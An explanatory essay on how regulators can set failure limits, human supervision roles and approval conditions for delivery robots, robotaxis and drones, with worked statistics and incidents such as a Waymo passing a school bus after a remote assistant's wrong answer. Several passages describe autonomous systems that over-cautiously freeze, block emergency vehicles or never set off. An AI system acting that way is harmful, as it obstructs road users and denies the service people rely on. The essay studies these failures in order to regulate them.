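A single failure can show that a failure mode exists. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes one from January 2026, based on the preliminary findings of federal investigators. A Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The event shows that a remote person can turn a car's correct decision into a wrong one, and this remains true however many miles the cars drive without incident. It doesn't show that the car was worse than the other vehicles, since five of them also passed the bus. The regulator can respond without knowing how often this failure happens, for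 example by requiring the car to stay stopped whenever its own sensors detect the stop arms.

A few runs can also show that a robot doesn't meet a limit. Suppose the town allows at most one dangerous crossing in 1,000. The company needs about 3,000 crossings with no dangerous ones to show with 95% confidence that the robot meets this limit. But if the robot only just met the limit, the chance of a dangerous crossing would be 1% in the first ten and 5% in the first 50. One dangerous crossing that early is good evidence that the robot doesn't meet the limit.

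This works only for runs that the town chose in advance. Ten robots that each cross forty roads a day make 400 crossings, so even at the permitted rate they would have a dangerous one every two or three days. A video of one dangerous crossing, picked from thousands, doesn't prove that the robots exceeded that rate. The town also needs the total number of crossings. Otherwise it will judge the robots by their worst crossing, which is the reverse of the mistake about the winning team.

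Regulators can also act on a few events when the possible harm is serious enough. On 17 November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), the company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo's 271 million miles would do little to help it contest such an order, because its published comparison with human drivers doesn't include freeways.

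## Setting the limit and the human duty from the evidence

An authority can withdraw a permission after a few serious events, but granting one takes more work. The authority fixes the operating domain, states the harm and the highest rate it will tolerate, and estimates the worst plausible failure rate from the challenge runs. It then chooses the lightest human role that keeps the remaining risk tolerable and tests people in that role. Finally, it attaches conditions, an expiry date and triggers for tightening or loosening the permission.

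### Domain, harm and tolerable rate

The town begins with unsignalled crossings in daylight, on a dry road, with cars at up to 30 km/h. It should also set a minimum for how readily the robots cross. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that an automated air traffic controller could keep the sky free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft. A delivery robot could likewise keep a perfect safety record by never leaving the kerb, so the town might require it to set off within two minutes on nine crossings out of ten.

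Fisher and colleagues also want regulators to write down what would be bad, including things so obvious that nobody spells them out for a human operator. For robots, one of these is stopping in the wrong place. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected public reports of vehicles that stopped for safety and caused trouble. In 2025 a food delivery robot hesitated while crossing a road and held up a fire engine, and in 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of a San Francisco neighbourhood. The town's list of harms should therefore include standing in a lane and blocking an emergency vehicle, as well as moving into a gap in traffic that is too short.

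The authority converts a tolerable number of accidents into a rate by dividing it by the total hours the fleet drives. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) repeats an example by Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues. A million vehicles each drive for an hour a day, and the authority accepts one catastrophic failure every 1,000 days. The fleet drives a billion hours in that time, so the limit is one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

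The town's ten robots make 400 crossings a day, or 146,000 a year. If the council will accept one or two collisions a year between a car and a robot, and its engineers guess that one dangerous crossing in 100 ends in a collision, the robots may have about 146 dangerous crossings a year, or one in every 1,000 crossings. The engineers can correct their guess as data come in, but how many collisions to accept is a political choice that contest results can't settle. Injuries to people need a separate and much lower limit.

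### From continuous control to later audit

An approval should list what the person must do and may do, rather than rely on the name of their role, because the same name can cover different duties. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports that one United Nations discussion paper uses "remote management" for driving, monitoring and assisting a vehicle from a distance, while a research paper uses it only for tasks other than driving.

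| Role | The person's duty | Who has to notice trouble | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous control | Steer the robot through every crossing | The person | The person's own errors |
| Release | Approve each crossing before the robot leaves the kerb | The robot and the person | Bad crossings that the person approves |
| Live supervision | Watch one robot and stop it if necessary | The person | Failures that the person misses or stops too late |
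| Remote supervision of several robots | Watch them all and stop any of them | The person, with divided attention | The same, plus failures that occur while another robot needs help |
| On call | Answer when the robot asks | The robot | Trouble that the robot doesn't recognise, and wrong answers |
| Later audit | Review logs and video afterwards | Nobody in time | Every failure of the robot |

The best choice is the least demanding human role that is adequate, because human attention costs money and people are bad at watching machines that rarely need them. An audit afterwards cannot prevent the accidents it reviews, but it can reveal a trend, and it is probably enough for a function whose failures do little harm, such as choosing a route along the pavement.

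Giving people a larger role isn't always safer, because people also make errors. In the Austin school bus case, a Waymo stopped correctly, then drove past the bus because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. All seven companies in Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* investigation, which began in February 2026, claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on that claim.

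The town can remove most of this risk with a two-key rule, under which the robot sets off only if both it and its supervisor judge the gap long enough. The supervisor can then stop the robot from crossing but can't make it cross. To test the rule, the organiser tells some supervisors to approve gaps that are too short and checks that the robot stays put.

### A worked crossing

In an invented example, a robot makes 300 crossings on the test road with remote-controlled dummy cars and nobody stepping in. One crossing is dangerous. The 95% upper bound on the robot's failure rate is about 1.6%, roughly 16 times the town's limit, so the town can't rely on later audit as the only safeguard.

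The organiser then tests live supervision by planting 50 faults while a supervisor watches the robot. The supervisor stops the robot in time in 45 cases. Late stops count as misses. With 5 misses in 50, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 20%.

Under live supervision, a dangerous crossing needs a failure by the robot and a miss by the supervisor. If the chance of a miss is the same for every kind of fault, the town can multiply the two rates:

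remaining risk = 1.57% × 19.9% ≈ 0.31% per crossing

Each bound has at most a 5% chance of being too low, so both bounds, and therefore their product, hold with at least 90% confidence. The product is about one dangerous crossing in 320, or about three times the limit. At that rate, ten robots with ten supervisors would make up to 1.25 dangerous crossings a day, while the limit allows 0.4.

The best estimate of the risk is far lower. One failure in 300 crossings times one miss in ten gives one dangerous crossing in 3,000, well within the limit. The town still has good reason to use the bound, because the company can reduce the uncertainty by paying for more runs and the people in the cars can't. If the robot failed only once in 1,000 crossings, the bound on its failure rate would drop to 0.47% and the remaining risk to 0.09%, just inside the limit.

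Until then, the town can try the next heavier role. In the release role, the robot waits at the kerb, so the person has time to look. If the organiser plants 50 bad crossings and the supervisor turns all of them down, the upper bound on the miss rate is 5.8% and the remaining risk is again about 0.09%. Release is therefore the lightest role that passes. The town now relies on three bounds instead of two, so the confidence it can claim that all of them hold falls slightly, to 85%.

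### When the multiplication goes wrong

The multiplication assumes that the supervisor is equally good at catching every kind of fault. Suppose the supervisor caught all 40 planted faults that were easy to see, such as a robot veering off its path, but missed five of the other ten, which were frozen pictures. The overall score is still 5 misses in 50. But if the robot's real failures all come from camera trouble, only the ten frozen pictures matter. Five misses in ten give a bound of 78%, and the remaining risk rises to 1.2%, about four times the first answer.

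In the worst case, one cause defeats both safeguards. If the supervisor sees the road through the same lens as the robot, and dirt on it hides a car from both, the risk goes back to 1.6%, as if there were no supervisor. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) makes the more general point that a test driver's chance of success in a self-driving car depends on which failures the software produces. A regulator should therefore plant faults in the same proportions as the robot's real ones. One failure in 300 crossings is almost no evidence of those proportions. When the regulator doesn't know them, it should calculate the risk using the kind of fault that supervisors miss most often.

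The answer also changes when one person watches ten robots. At the earlier figure of 15 seconds of attention every 5 minutes, each robot occupies the supervisor 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of the other nine robots needs the supervisor when the tenth fails is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. If a supervisor busy with one robot misses any fault in another, and a free supervisor misses up to 20% of faults, the miss rate is up to 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.20, or about 50%.

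| Case | Bound on robot failures | Miss rate used | Remaining risk per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can step in | 1.6% | 100% | 1.6% |
| One supervisor per robot, every kind of fault equally easy to catch | 1.6% | 20% | 0.31% |
| One supervisor per robot, all real failures are frozen pictures | 1.6% | 78% | 1.2% |
| One supervisor for ten robots | 1.6% | 50% | 0.78% |
| A person releases each crossing and catches all 50 bad ones | 1.6% | 5.8% | 0.09% |

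The figure for ten robots is pessimistic in that a busy supervisor may still glance at the other screens, but optimistic in assuming that the robots get into trouble independently. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but some sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe. The requests came all at once and formed a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

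Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). These assistants answer questions and don't watch the cars, so the ratio isn't evidence about live supervision. It may work well on an ordinary day, but the town should test a bad day by making all ten robots call for help at once.

Researchers agree more on the problem than on the remedy. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) cites the argument that nobody can help one vehicle and oversee a whole fleet at the same time, so it gives the two jobs to different people. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) raises the question of how many extra operators a control room needs once one operator has taken over a vehicle, which an authority would also have to answer. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed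 Traffic* (2021) describes a method, borrowed from air traffic control, that alerts the supervisor only when two vehicles could reach the same point at the same time. This would spare the town's supervisor most of the watching, but only if the robot has detected the car.

The town has a simpler remedy because its robots can wait. It can forbid any robot to leave the kerb while the supervisor is dealing with another. This removes most of the 37%, leaving only cases where a robot is already in the road, but it makes some deliveries late.

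### Supervisors who tire or trust too much

The test with 50 planted faults probably overstates how well the supervisor would perform in normal operation. Someone who faces 50 faults in an afternoon knows that the next one is coming. A robot that makes forty crossings a day and fails once in 300 crossings would fail only every seven or eight days, so its supervisor would not have that warning.

Psychologists call the resulting loss of attention the vigilance decrement. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) defines it as a person becoming less likely to spot rare but important events the longer they watch. Railways have long used pedals or buttons that drivers must press at intervals to show that they are awake. Drivers learn to press them automatically, even when they have lost track of what is happening around them. Requiring the town's supervisors to click a box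 every ten minutes would very likely produce little evidence that they are paying attention.

Better screens and signals may help. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people monitor simulated cars and drones as up to three other vehicles suddenly closed in. Some trials used only screens, some only a vest that vibrated on the side of the danger, and some both. Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone, even when the screens were off, and rated their workload no higher. They rated their awareness lower and their workload higher for drones than for cars.

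But the danger came after about ten seconds, so the experiment can't show what happens in the fourth hour. The participants were students and researchers aged 24 to 35. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their questionnaire reflects people's confidence more closely than their knowledge. The study supports trying a vibrating signal in the town's control room but gives no basis for assuming a lower miss rate.

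Over-trust is harder to fix, because it grows as the robot improves. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three expert workshops, that people may over-trust a system whose workings they can't see. They also note a lack of realistic test sites for human-machine teams. If a software update cut the robot's failures to one in 3,000 crossings, its supervisor would see a real failure about every 75 days. The supervisor's miss rate might then rise well above the old 10%, which would cancel part of the gain from the better software.

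The best response to both problems is to keep planting faults after approval, for as long as the service runs, so that testing is part of the daily work. The company's software could show each supervisor two false faults per shift, such as a frozen picture, while the robot waits safely at the kerb. After 25 shifts the town would have 50 new results under real working conditions. Supervisors would also see faults more often, which should help them stay alert.

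The conditions should also cover working hours. The Straits Times' *No hands on steering wheel, but fully alert* describes a safety operator on Singapore's driverless shuttles who works from about 8 am to 6:30 pm and gets up to stretch every two hours. While carrying passengers, he has to be ready to take over at any moment. One person's account can't show that such a shift is too long, but a company can test this by comparing how many planted faults its staff catch in the first and last hours.

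### From the test road to the street

A robot may also perform better at a contest site than on other streets, since even small changes to a scene can alter the result. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that driving software can pass a test and then fail it after the testers rotate all the vehicles on the map, without changing their speeds or the distances between them. The paper also describes a car that was merging properly but stopped and waited when the testers added a second vehicle that shouldn't have affected its decision.

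More realistic test roads help only up to a point, and the town can't prove much about how a system will perform on the street without running it there. Topcu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma, since a system should have assurance before it is widely deployed, but completing that assurance requires wide deployment. They suggest that regulators take calculated risks to resolve it.

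The release role is well suited to this. On the real street, the robot records its own judgement of each gap before it receives the person's decision. Every crossing then tests the software, while the person's veto protects road users. The ten robots would produce 400 judgements a day. If their failure rate on the street were 5% instead of 1.6%, the first 50 crossings would have a 92% chance of including at least one bad judgement. However, the record covers only the decision to set off, so it doesn't show how the robot would have behaved in the middle of the road on a crossing that the person refused.

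### What an assessor would add

A safety assessor would check how the 300 crossings were collected before accepting the 1.6% bound. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. If all 300 crossings came from one robot at one site on one day, the assessor would raise the bound.

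Assessors also use evidence from outside the test, such as code analysis and the record of similar systems. In a Bayesian calculation, they start with a belief about the failure rate and update it using the observed runs. The weak point is that a company can choose a starting belief that suits it. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, therefore calculate with a collection of starting beliefs and report the worst result. Their method gives the chance that the software will run without failure, which is often easier to use than a failure rate. For the town's robots, even the best estimate of one failure in 300 crossings leaves only a 26% chance of completing a day's 400 crossings without a failure if no person helps.

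Fisher and colleagues propose that the assessor examine how the authority licenses people for the same job and what it assumes about them. Nobody tests whether a human courier will hurry out of the road when a siren sounds, or keep away from a child chasing a ball. For a robot, each of these assumptions has to become a requirement with its own test. Some existing tests also have to change, because software can memorise the answers to a written exam without being able to apply them.

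For a supervised system, the assessor would also examine the control room. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, a 2026 paper on driving software, argues that the safety case for supervised driving must treat driver monitoring, the interface and how people step in as parts of the system. So if a company redesigns its supervisors' screen, it has changed the product that the town approved, even if the robots are the same.

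### Conditions, expiry and triggers

The town can now write an approval that lets the robots cross unsignalled roads only in daylight, on dry surfaces, where cars travel at up to 30 km/h, and after a trained person has released each crossing. The approval should limit the delay between the camera and the supervisor's screen. Markey's office found average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds among the companies that answered, and each had apparently chosen its own threshold. The approval should also require the company to hand over every intervention record, since all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their remote staff step in.

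The hardest condition concerns software updates. Strictly, the 300 crossings are evidence only about the software version that made them. An update can introduce new faults or fail to fix the old one, as happened with Waymo's cars and school buses in Austin. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the school district counted five incidents in November 2025 after Waymo had issued an update to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software in December, and the car that followed the wrong advice passed a stopped school bus in January. Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall didn't fully fix the problem.

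A ban on updates would be worse because it would keep known faults on the street. Topcu and colleagues recommend verifying a system provisionally and then continually rechecking the assumptions, and they ask when an update means recertifying the machine, the operators or both. Under the release role, the town can recheck the robot in less than a day by having the ten machines repeat 300 crossings, although it should spread them over a week to cover more conditions. In Singapore, safety operators try new software on a test vehicle before it goes into the passenger shuttles, and the town could require the same.

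Rechecking the supervisors takes longer. An update changes the mix of failures and so the chance that a person will catch them, so the company needs to plant another 50 faults, which takes 25 shifts at two a day. If supervisors had moved to a lighter role, they should go back to releasing each crossing until both counts are complete. Because companies will want to label most updates as minor, the approval should treat every update as major unless the town's assessor agrees in advance that it can't affect what the robot sees, decides or does.

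The approval should lapse after a year even without an update, because streets, traffic and staff change too. Between renewals, numerical triggers would avoid an argument after each incident. At the limit of one dangerous crossing in 1,000, the ten robots would average 2.8 dangerous crossings a week. The town could suspend the crossings after seven dangerous ones in a week. A fleet exactly at the limit would reach seven by chance about once in 41 weeks, while a fleet at three times the limit would do so in nearly three weeks out of four. The town should also count near misses, hard braking by drivers and gaps that were barely long enough, since these warning signs are more common than accidents and show a change sooner.

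Some events should trigger a suspension the first time they happen, including any injury and any robot leaving the kerb without a release. To decide whether to loosen oversight, the town would check the robot's own judgements, recorded before the person decided. If no more than six of 12,000 judgements were bad over 30 days of service, the town could be 95% confident that the robot meets the limit without a person's veto. A robot that still failed once in 300 crossings would make about 40 bad judgements in that time. A robot that passed should first have a supervisor on call for a trial period on a few crossings, because its record would cover only the moment of leaving the kerb.

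## What approval rules accept as evidence

The town in the example could decide which evidence to accept. An authority that approves driverless buses, delivery drones or AI software for hiring staff must follow a legal procedure, which determines whether a challenge result can affect the decision. A result counts formally if the law requires the authority to consider it, and informally if the company may add it to its file and the authority may decide how much weight to give it. In late 2026, several of the most important rules are so new that they don't apply yet.

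### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

In the EU, Japan and South Korea, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can force a recall afterwards. The UN has therefore written two versions of its rules on automated driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and that they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that the US, China and others may choose to turn into national law.

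WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle rules, voted for the new framework on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The vote didn't bring the rules into force, though readers of UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) could easily conclude that it did. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) told member countries that the Regulation, No. 185, counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It enters into force only then, so no company can obtain an approval under it before the end of January 2027.

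A co-chair of the group that drafted Regulation No. 185 told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on a company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The regulation has no equivalent of a driving test with a pass mark, but the manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

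| Part of the evidence | What the manufacturer has to provide | What a challenge could add |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Proof that the company finds and controls risks, which the authority audits | Very little |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and supporting evidence | Support for one claim, or a reason to doubt it |
| Simulation, track tests and road tests | Results across foreseeable situations, with proof that the tests are credible | Independent runs for checking the simulation |
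| Monitoring in service | Reports of significant safety events after sale | Nothing, because it covers real traffic |

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its shuttle stops for pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars at night. The shuttle stopped in nearly all of 10,000 simulated variations of the scene, and in all 60 runs at a public challenge. On their own, the 60 runs show only that the failure rate is below about 5%, which is far too weak for a city street. They're much more useful as a check on the simulation. If the shuttle stops 2 metres short of the pedestrian in simulation but stopped only 1 metre short on the challenge course, the assessor has good reason to distrust the simulated results.

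Physical tests on the manufacturer's own track can serve the same purpose, but the manufacturer chooses the scene. It also chooses what goes in its safety case, so it could leave out a challenge in which the shuttle did badly. If the organiser has published every run, the assessor can look up the result and ask about it. This is probably the greatest advantage of a public challenge over a private test.

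Rankings are poor evidence under these rules, because beating other shuttles doesn't show that a shuttle drives as well as a careful person. Organisers who want their results to support approvals should test trained drivers on the same course under the same conditions, much as DARPA compared its triage teams with medics who had no robots.

### Vehicle approval in the EU

The EU already has a binding rule. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lets authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles that carry passengers or goods in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and of cars that park themselves in predefined car parks. It covers only the legal categories for passenger and goods vehicles, so it doesn't apply to pavement robots.

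The manufacturer sets the operating domain, including limits for rain, fog, light and time of day. It also sets the criteria for acceptable risk, taking into account accident data and the performance of competent and careful drivers where these are available. It then describes the scenarios it chose, its methods and tools, the results and their uncertainty. The approval authority, or a testing organisation working for it, assesses all this and tests the vehicle. After approval, the manufacturer has to report data on the vehicle in service.

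A manufacturer could include a challenge result in its account of its validation, and a confidence bound would fit naturally in the required statement of uncertainty. The result couldn't replace the authority's own tests. At most, the authority's testing organisation could attend a challenge and measure some runs by the regulation's procedures. Those runs might then count because of who measured them and how, regardless of any prize.

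*New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commission removed the limit on the number of self-parking cars that manufacturers may have approved. The Commission also added technical requirements and selected test scenarios for parking at very low speed. It is sensible for the regulator to allow large numbers first where the operating domain is narrow and the cars are slow.

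### What the vehicle rules require of remote operators

The 2022 EU regulation allows a "remote intervention operator" to start or switch off the driving system, request a safe stop, and confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary. After a safe stop, the operator may also ask the system to move to a better place at no more than 6 km/h. The operator may not drive the vehicle. Confirming a proposed manoeuvre is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, and is the same job as releasing the delivery robot from the kerb.

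Results achieved by remote control are therefore almost useless for an EU approval. These include all results from the Avatar XPRIZE and those from the parts of the Triage Challenge in which a pilot had the controls. A company could use a challenge result only if the judges recorded that the operators had stayed within these limits.

The regulation requires something close to a log of interventions. The vehicle must record every request it sends to the remote operator and every input it receives, with the place, time and software version. The time needs to be accurate only to within a second, which is good enough for counting interventions but too coarse for judging reaction times. In the Urban Challenge, officials paused MIT's car 0.4 seconds before it hit Cornell's, and a log accurate only to within a second couldn't show how late the pause came.

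If the safety concept includes a remote operator, the vehicle must have cameras covering its interior and surroundings, and an audiovisual link for passengers. The requirements set no maximum number of vehicles per operator and no time limit for an answer. According to Europalov, a Norwegian service that tracks EU legislation, the 2026 amendment had to adapt several definitions to fit the UN framework. A company should therefore check the consolidated text for the operator's exact powers.

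Member states can regulate the people involved in remote operation. France requires remote operators to have an authorisation and a driving licence for the category of vehicle, according to DGITM (2024), the French government's transport directorate. France also separates the operator, who carries out interventions, from a supervisor, who checks that operators follow procedures. Meeting these requirements doesn't show how well an operator notices a fault.

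Regulation No. 185 is vaguer than the EU's text. It refers to remote activities 19 times but defines only one of them, remote termination, according to a proposal for a second version summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The proposal calls for separate definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention, but the drafting group had not agreed on definitions. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" as the same thing, in which a person helps with decisions such as when to overtake while the system continues to do all of the driving. Officials were still revising the guidance in September 2026, so an authority has little basis for limiting how many vehicles one person supports.

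The UN rules are clearer about people inside the vehicle. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, distinguishes features that need a person to take over on request from those that don't. For the first kind, the system must check that the person is ready before handing over control, and bring the vehicle to a safe state if nobody responds. An organiser could test this easily by having some drivers ignore the request.

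### Great Britain: nobody watching

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car with a live supervisor ready to press stop therefore isn't travelling autonomously, however rarely the supervisor has to act, but a car that calls for advice when it needs help can be.

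This affects which challenge runs a company could use as evidence. In the Urban Challenge and the Triage Challenge, people stood ready to stop the robots. Such runs can show that a vehicle drove well under supervision, but the British authority has to decide whether it drives safely and legally with nobody watching. The organiser could bring the runs closer to unsupervised driving by using dummies and remote-controlled cars, so that nobody needs to hold a stop button.

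The transport secretary applies a statement of safety principles when approving a vehicle. The Act requires the government to write these with the aim that self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company takes legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives. If no one on board has to be able to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journeys and deal with problems. The Act doesn't prescribe a specific test, so a company could submit a challenge result as part of its case. The Act also makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold it, so it would be risky for a company to submit only its good runs and conceal the rest.

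Most of this is still a framework without detailed rules. In June 2025 the government announced that companies could run small pilot services without a safety driver from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme, and that the full system would follow in the second half of 2027. The principles and regulations that complete the Act will determine the details that matter most for challenges, such as how much evidence is enough and how the government will compare a vehicle with a careful driver.

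### The United States

As of May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force, according to Inside Global Tech. In The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, Mark Fagan, who leads Harvard's research on autonomous vehicle policy, describes federal involvement so far as voluntary guidelines. Existing vehicle standards still apply, but manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles comply, so in most cases there is no federal approval decision that a challenge result could influence.

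The main exception concerns vehicles that lack equipment the standards require, such as manual controls. Manufacturers can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for an exemption, usually by arguing that the vehicle is at least as safe without that equipment. A company could include challenge results in its request, but a request about missing mirrors or pedals would depend mostly on other evidence.

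The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, as introduced in the House, would require manufacturers to submit safety cases and would override state law on the design of automated vehicles. Fagan would go further and have the federal government certify the vehicles' safety, leaving the states to regulate how they operate. The federal government has also taken part in the UN work, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Notice and Request for Comment* sought public comment on the global template. If NHTSA adopted the template, American companies would face nearly the same evidence rules as European ones.

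Until then, the states decide most of what happens on the road. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes California's testing requirements as strict and the frameworks in Arizona and Texas as more permissive. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public service. A company could mention a challenge in its application, but its progress from one permit to the next depends mainly on its record on public roads. Regulators can also withdraw a permission based on the same kind of evidence, as California did when it ordered Waymo's cars off the freeways in November 2026.

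### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107, the current US rules for small commercial drones, requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight and fly only one at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive these limits for individual operations. A challenge result could support a waiver application, and this is the simplest informal route for using such results under US law.

The FAA still decides on advanced operations case by case. RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026) reports that Skyways obtained permission to fly an autonomous aircraft from Louisiana to a Shell platform offshore. The planned flight resembled a challenge task, with a pipeline inspection and a simulated delivery, but the FAA had to approve it first. A contest on a closed site could test the same aircraft earlier, including with faults that would be too risky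 to introduce above a working oil platform.

A new set of rules, Part 108, would replace many of these individual waivers with routine permission. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025 and sent the final version to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, that the review was still going on. The final version was not public when the FAA submitted it (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), so only the proposal can be analyzed.

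Under the proposal, nobody would need a pilot's licence, because the FAA expects these drones to rely on technology for safety instead of on a person's intervention, according to a passage quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules* (2025). A flight coordinator would oversee the drones and give high-level commands. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports companies' objection that this effectively rules out direct manual control. The objection has some force, since the FAA would be removing a safeguard that the companies now use. But a person who hardly ever flies by hand may not do it well in an emergency. A challenge could measure this by having coordinators take control of a failing drone after several uneventful hours.

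The proposal limits how many drones a company may fly at once under a permit, the simpler of its two kinds of permission. According to DroneLife (2025), the limit is 100 for package delivery and 25 for agriculture, surveying and public services. These limits apply to the company, not to each coordinator, so on their own they would let a company fly 100 delivery drones with one coordinator. At the delivery robots' rate of 15 seconds of attention every 5 minutes, 100 drones would need at least five people, and more if many drones needed attention at once, as they very likely would in a thunderstorm. A regulator could use a challenge to find a defensible number of drones per coordinator, because the organiser can add drones until coordinators start to miss faults.

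Part 108 would also change which aircraft has to give way. Crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to yield to these drones, except in places such as around airports and over the most densely populated districts. The FAA reopened public comment on this change in January 2026, and a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance. Challenge organisers should therefore include aircraft that don't broadcast. Otherwise drones could pass the challenge by listening for signals, and the results would not show how they behave when they have to yield to an aircraft that sends none.

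Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet technical standards that the FAA has accepted. A contest could produce a test method that a standards body then adopts, as happened with rescue robots. The FAA itself has relied on data from a pilot programme called BEYOND, in which state, local and tribal governments worked with drone operators. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations* reports that the programme logged more than 70,000 flights, 48,000 of them beyond the pilot's sight, and that the FAA says the data helped inform the new rule. If a certain kind of accident never happened in 48,000 independent flights, its rate would very likely be below one in 16,000 flights. A contest could not produce that many flights, but it can stage emergencies that rarely occur in ordinary ones.

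### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to software as well as machines. Its strictest ordinary duties cover high-risk systems. These are either systems for sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams or assessing creditworthiness, or AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice abnormal behaviour, interpret its output correctly, override it or decide not to use it, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The degree of oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. For most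 systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. The organisation using a high-risk system must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act requires these qualities without setting a maximum miss rate, a response time or a limit on how many systems one person may oversee, so a provider could comply on paper with a stop button and a training course. A challenge could measure how well the oversight works. For a hiring system, the organiser could give overseers a set of applications that includes 50 good candidates whom the software wrongly rejected, and count how many they reinstate. If they reinstate only 20, the human oversight is ineffective, however well designed the interface is.

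Under Article 9, providers must test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds that they set beforehand. A published challenge score could meet this requirement if the provider committed to the threshold before the runs, but probably not if it picked the most flattering metric afterwards. The results would go into the technical documentation. For most of the sensitive uses, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside body, so an authority might see the challenge result only if it later inspects the file. Providers that follow official European standards are legally presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover, so a contest again has its best chance of lasting influence if it supplies a test method for a standard.

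Sandboxes have a stronger legal position than challenges. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests a system for a limited time under the supervision of an authority, which then writes an exit report. Article 57 requires market inspectors and the bodies that assess compliance to take these reports positively into account. If an authority ran a challenge within a sandbox, its report on each system would have formal weight, but the challenge ranking would not.

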